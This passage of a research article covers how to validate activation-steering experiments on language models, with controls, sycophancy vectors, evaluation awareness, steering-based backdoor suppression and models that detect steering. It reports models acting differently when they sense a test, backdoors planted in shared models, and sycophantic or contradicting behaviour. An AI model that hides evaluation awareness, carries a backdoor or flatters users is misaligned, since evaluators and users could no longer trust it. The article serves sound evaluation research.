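The random directions raised the log odds by 1.12 on average, 26.5 percent of the vector's effect of 4.23, so a disturbance with no intended meaning still made Qwen look less sycophantic. Without this comparison, the full 4.23 would have been credited to the concept. The sign test gives a lower estimate for the disturbance. Reversing the vector changed the log odds by −3.90, so the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the sign is only 0.17. The two estimates may differ because some directions disturb a model more than others.

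The vector failed against the shuffled labels, with p at 1.6 percent when Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 1 percent in advance. That sounds worse than it is. All four shuffled vectors that beat the original had a cosine of at least 0.80 with it, so they were close copies. Shuffling leaves copies behind because of what happens when the researcher rescales the result. If every pair differed along exactly the same line, each shuffled average would lie on that line too, and rescaling it would give back either the original vector or its exact reverse. In general, the typical size of the cosine is about

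A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the original direction with length 1, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is therefore close to 1 when most of each pair's difference lies along the common direction. More pairs don't help, since they shrink the top and the bottom of the fraction equally. For this vector, A was 0.61. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all in related Qwen models, the measured value ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

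Shuffled labels become a harder test the more the pairs agree, because the shuffled vectors then look more like the original vector or its reverse. Luo and colleagues stress that the test is still valid, but they recommend reporting the cosines beside the result. Failing to beat near-copies of the original vector is weak evidence that the concept didn't matter.

Directions quite different from the vector also had much of its effect. Across all 960 controls, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector, or 73 degrees away from it, had 73 percent of its effect, and those with a cosine of 0.5 had 85 percent. Outperforming random directions therefore shows that the vector's direction is useful, but many quite different vectors would outperform them too. The pattern comes from one behaviour at one layer, and it pools three kinds of control that also differ in other ways.

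Luo and colleagues also required that the vector not backfire more than the controls did on its worst questions, and it failed this test against all three kinds of control. The seventh-worst of 128 questions moved 1.5 in the wrong direction. To show that a vector could pass, they ran the whole procedure on vectors for switching from English to French, which passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxicity passed only in DeepSeek. The procedure can therefore detect a strong effect, but nobody knows how often it misses a weaker one.

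Matching on KL divergence is a limited way to compare effects on capability, because the divergence counts any change in output, whether an error or a harmless change of wording. The divergence also depends on which neutral prompts are used. A method that acts only on test-like text would barely change the model's output on neutral prompts, so matching could assign it a very large strength.

### A change with more than one explanation

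Even a vector that outperforms every control may be changing something other than the concept it is named for. Luo and colleagues checked this with 64 science facts, each used in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. A less sycophantic model should correct the first user and agree with the second. They tested two models with two ways of scoring the answers. Scores improved in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but fell in three of them when the user was right. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model contradict users in general.

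Results differed for free-form answers. Three human raters found that steering raised the share of DeepSeek's answers with the correct fact by 17.2 points when the user was wrong and didn't lower it when the user was right. Qwen improved by only 1.6 points. Luo and colleagues had required an automatic judge to score 0.80 on a measure of agreement, but it scored 0.56, so they didn't base their main conclusions on its ratings. Many of the studies described earlier depend on automatic judges.

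Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a deeper split between what a model reports about itself and what it does. They built vectors in nine ways and tested them on four models, using two questionnaires about risk and two risk-taking tasks. Vectors from descriptions of personality beat the random controls in 31 of 40 questionnaire comparisons but in none of the 40 behavioural ones. Vectors from the model's own choices beat the controls in all 16 behavioural comparisons but didn't noticeably change the questionnaire answers.

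Only vectors from task instructions affected both behaviour and self-report, and they did so weakly. Much of their effect on behaviour came from verbal shortcuts. When the researchers removed twelve directions for these shortcuts, mostly cues about quantity, 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74 percent for vectors from the model's own choices. By combining a vector for behaviour with one for self-report, the researchers made the two agree in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the model often described itself as cautious while taking risks, or as risk-taking while acting cautiously.

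Evaluators face a similar gap when a steered model stops mentioning tests. The steering may have changed only what the model writes about its situation, or it may have changed the model's behaviour through a separate mechanism. This is only an analogy, because risk-taking isn't evaluation awareness, but the GLM-5 results are compatible with it.

Another check is to change the model's awareness without steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which tell a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. If removing these instructions produced the same misbehaviour as a steering vector, the misbehaviour would be less likely to be a side effect of editing activations. But less deliberation could still explain both results, since a model without those instructions may also think less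 carefully about what it is doing.

The idea that each direction has one meaning may be wrong. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model toward an unrelated third task. He set out to find such vectors, so the result doesn't show that ordinary differences of means behave this way. It does show that a control run at one strength isn't enough to validate the vector at another, and it makes the reversals in GLM-5 less surprising.

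### A backdoor that random directions switched off as well

In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to suppress backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. They tested 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction. Anyone who alters a model's weights in this way could add a backdoor at the same time.

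An earlier Anthropic post used simple probes, or linear classifiers, to detect models with hidden behaviours. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in that post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. Like the attention heads that ITI selects, a probe's direction can carry information about a behaviour without influencing it.

No single push disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues warn, as others have in several earlier studies, that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage to written answers. An evaluator who checked only whether the backdoor still worked and how the model scored on such a benchmark could therefore mistake a broken model for a repaired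 one.

### Models that notice the steering

Controls rely on the assumption that the model doesn't detect the intervention. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that seven models learned, through fine-tuning, to detect an added steering vector and identify its concept. The best model detected 95.5 percent of vectors for concepts absent from its training. A model with this ability might treat steering as a sign that it is being tested, which would defeat the purpose of steering it toward "real".

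It is less clear whether models can detect an injected concept without special training. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of such experiments on many models and calls the results "fairly messy", because other factors explain much of the apparent detection. In Vogel's example of one such factor, a model given a vector for bread at 500 times normal strength said it had detected the injected concept half the time, but it also answered "yes" to half of the unrelated control questions. At 20 times normal strength, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't show this confusion.

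Control vectors also help if a model detects only that something is wrong, because it should then react in much the same way to an unrelated vector that disturbs it equally. They can't help if the model detects the particular concept and responds to that.

### What a steering result should report

At a minimum, someone who claims that a concept changed a model's behaviour should report:

1. **The edit:** both sets of texts behind the vector, the layers and tokens, and the strength relative to the length of the activations.
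2. **The choice of strength:** how the researchers chose it, and whether they had already seen the target behaviour. The same rule should set the strength of the controls.
3. **The whole curve:** results at several strengths and in both directions, with the unsteered model beside them.
4. **The controls:** at least 19 random directions and 19 unrelated pairs, matched on KL divergence, with the spread of their effects as well as the average. If there are shuffled labels, their cosines with the real vector belong here too.
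5. **The opposite case:** prompts where the intended change should make no difference or should point the other way, such as a user who is right.
6. **Speech and action separately:** how often the model mentions the concept, and what it does when it doesn't.
7. **The cost:** knowledge, written answers and finished tasks under the same steering, for the vector and the controls alike, including any answers that the researchers discarded as broken.

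A negative result also needs a check of how strong an effect must be before the experiment can detect it. Luo and colleagues recommend doing this by testing directions with a known resemblance to the target.
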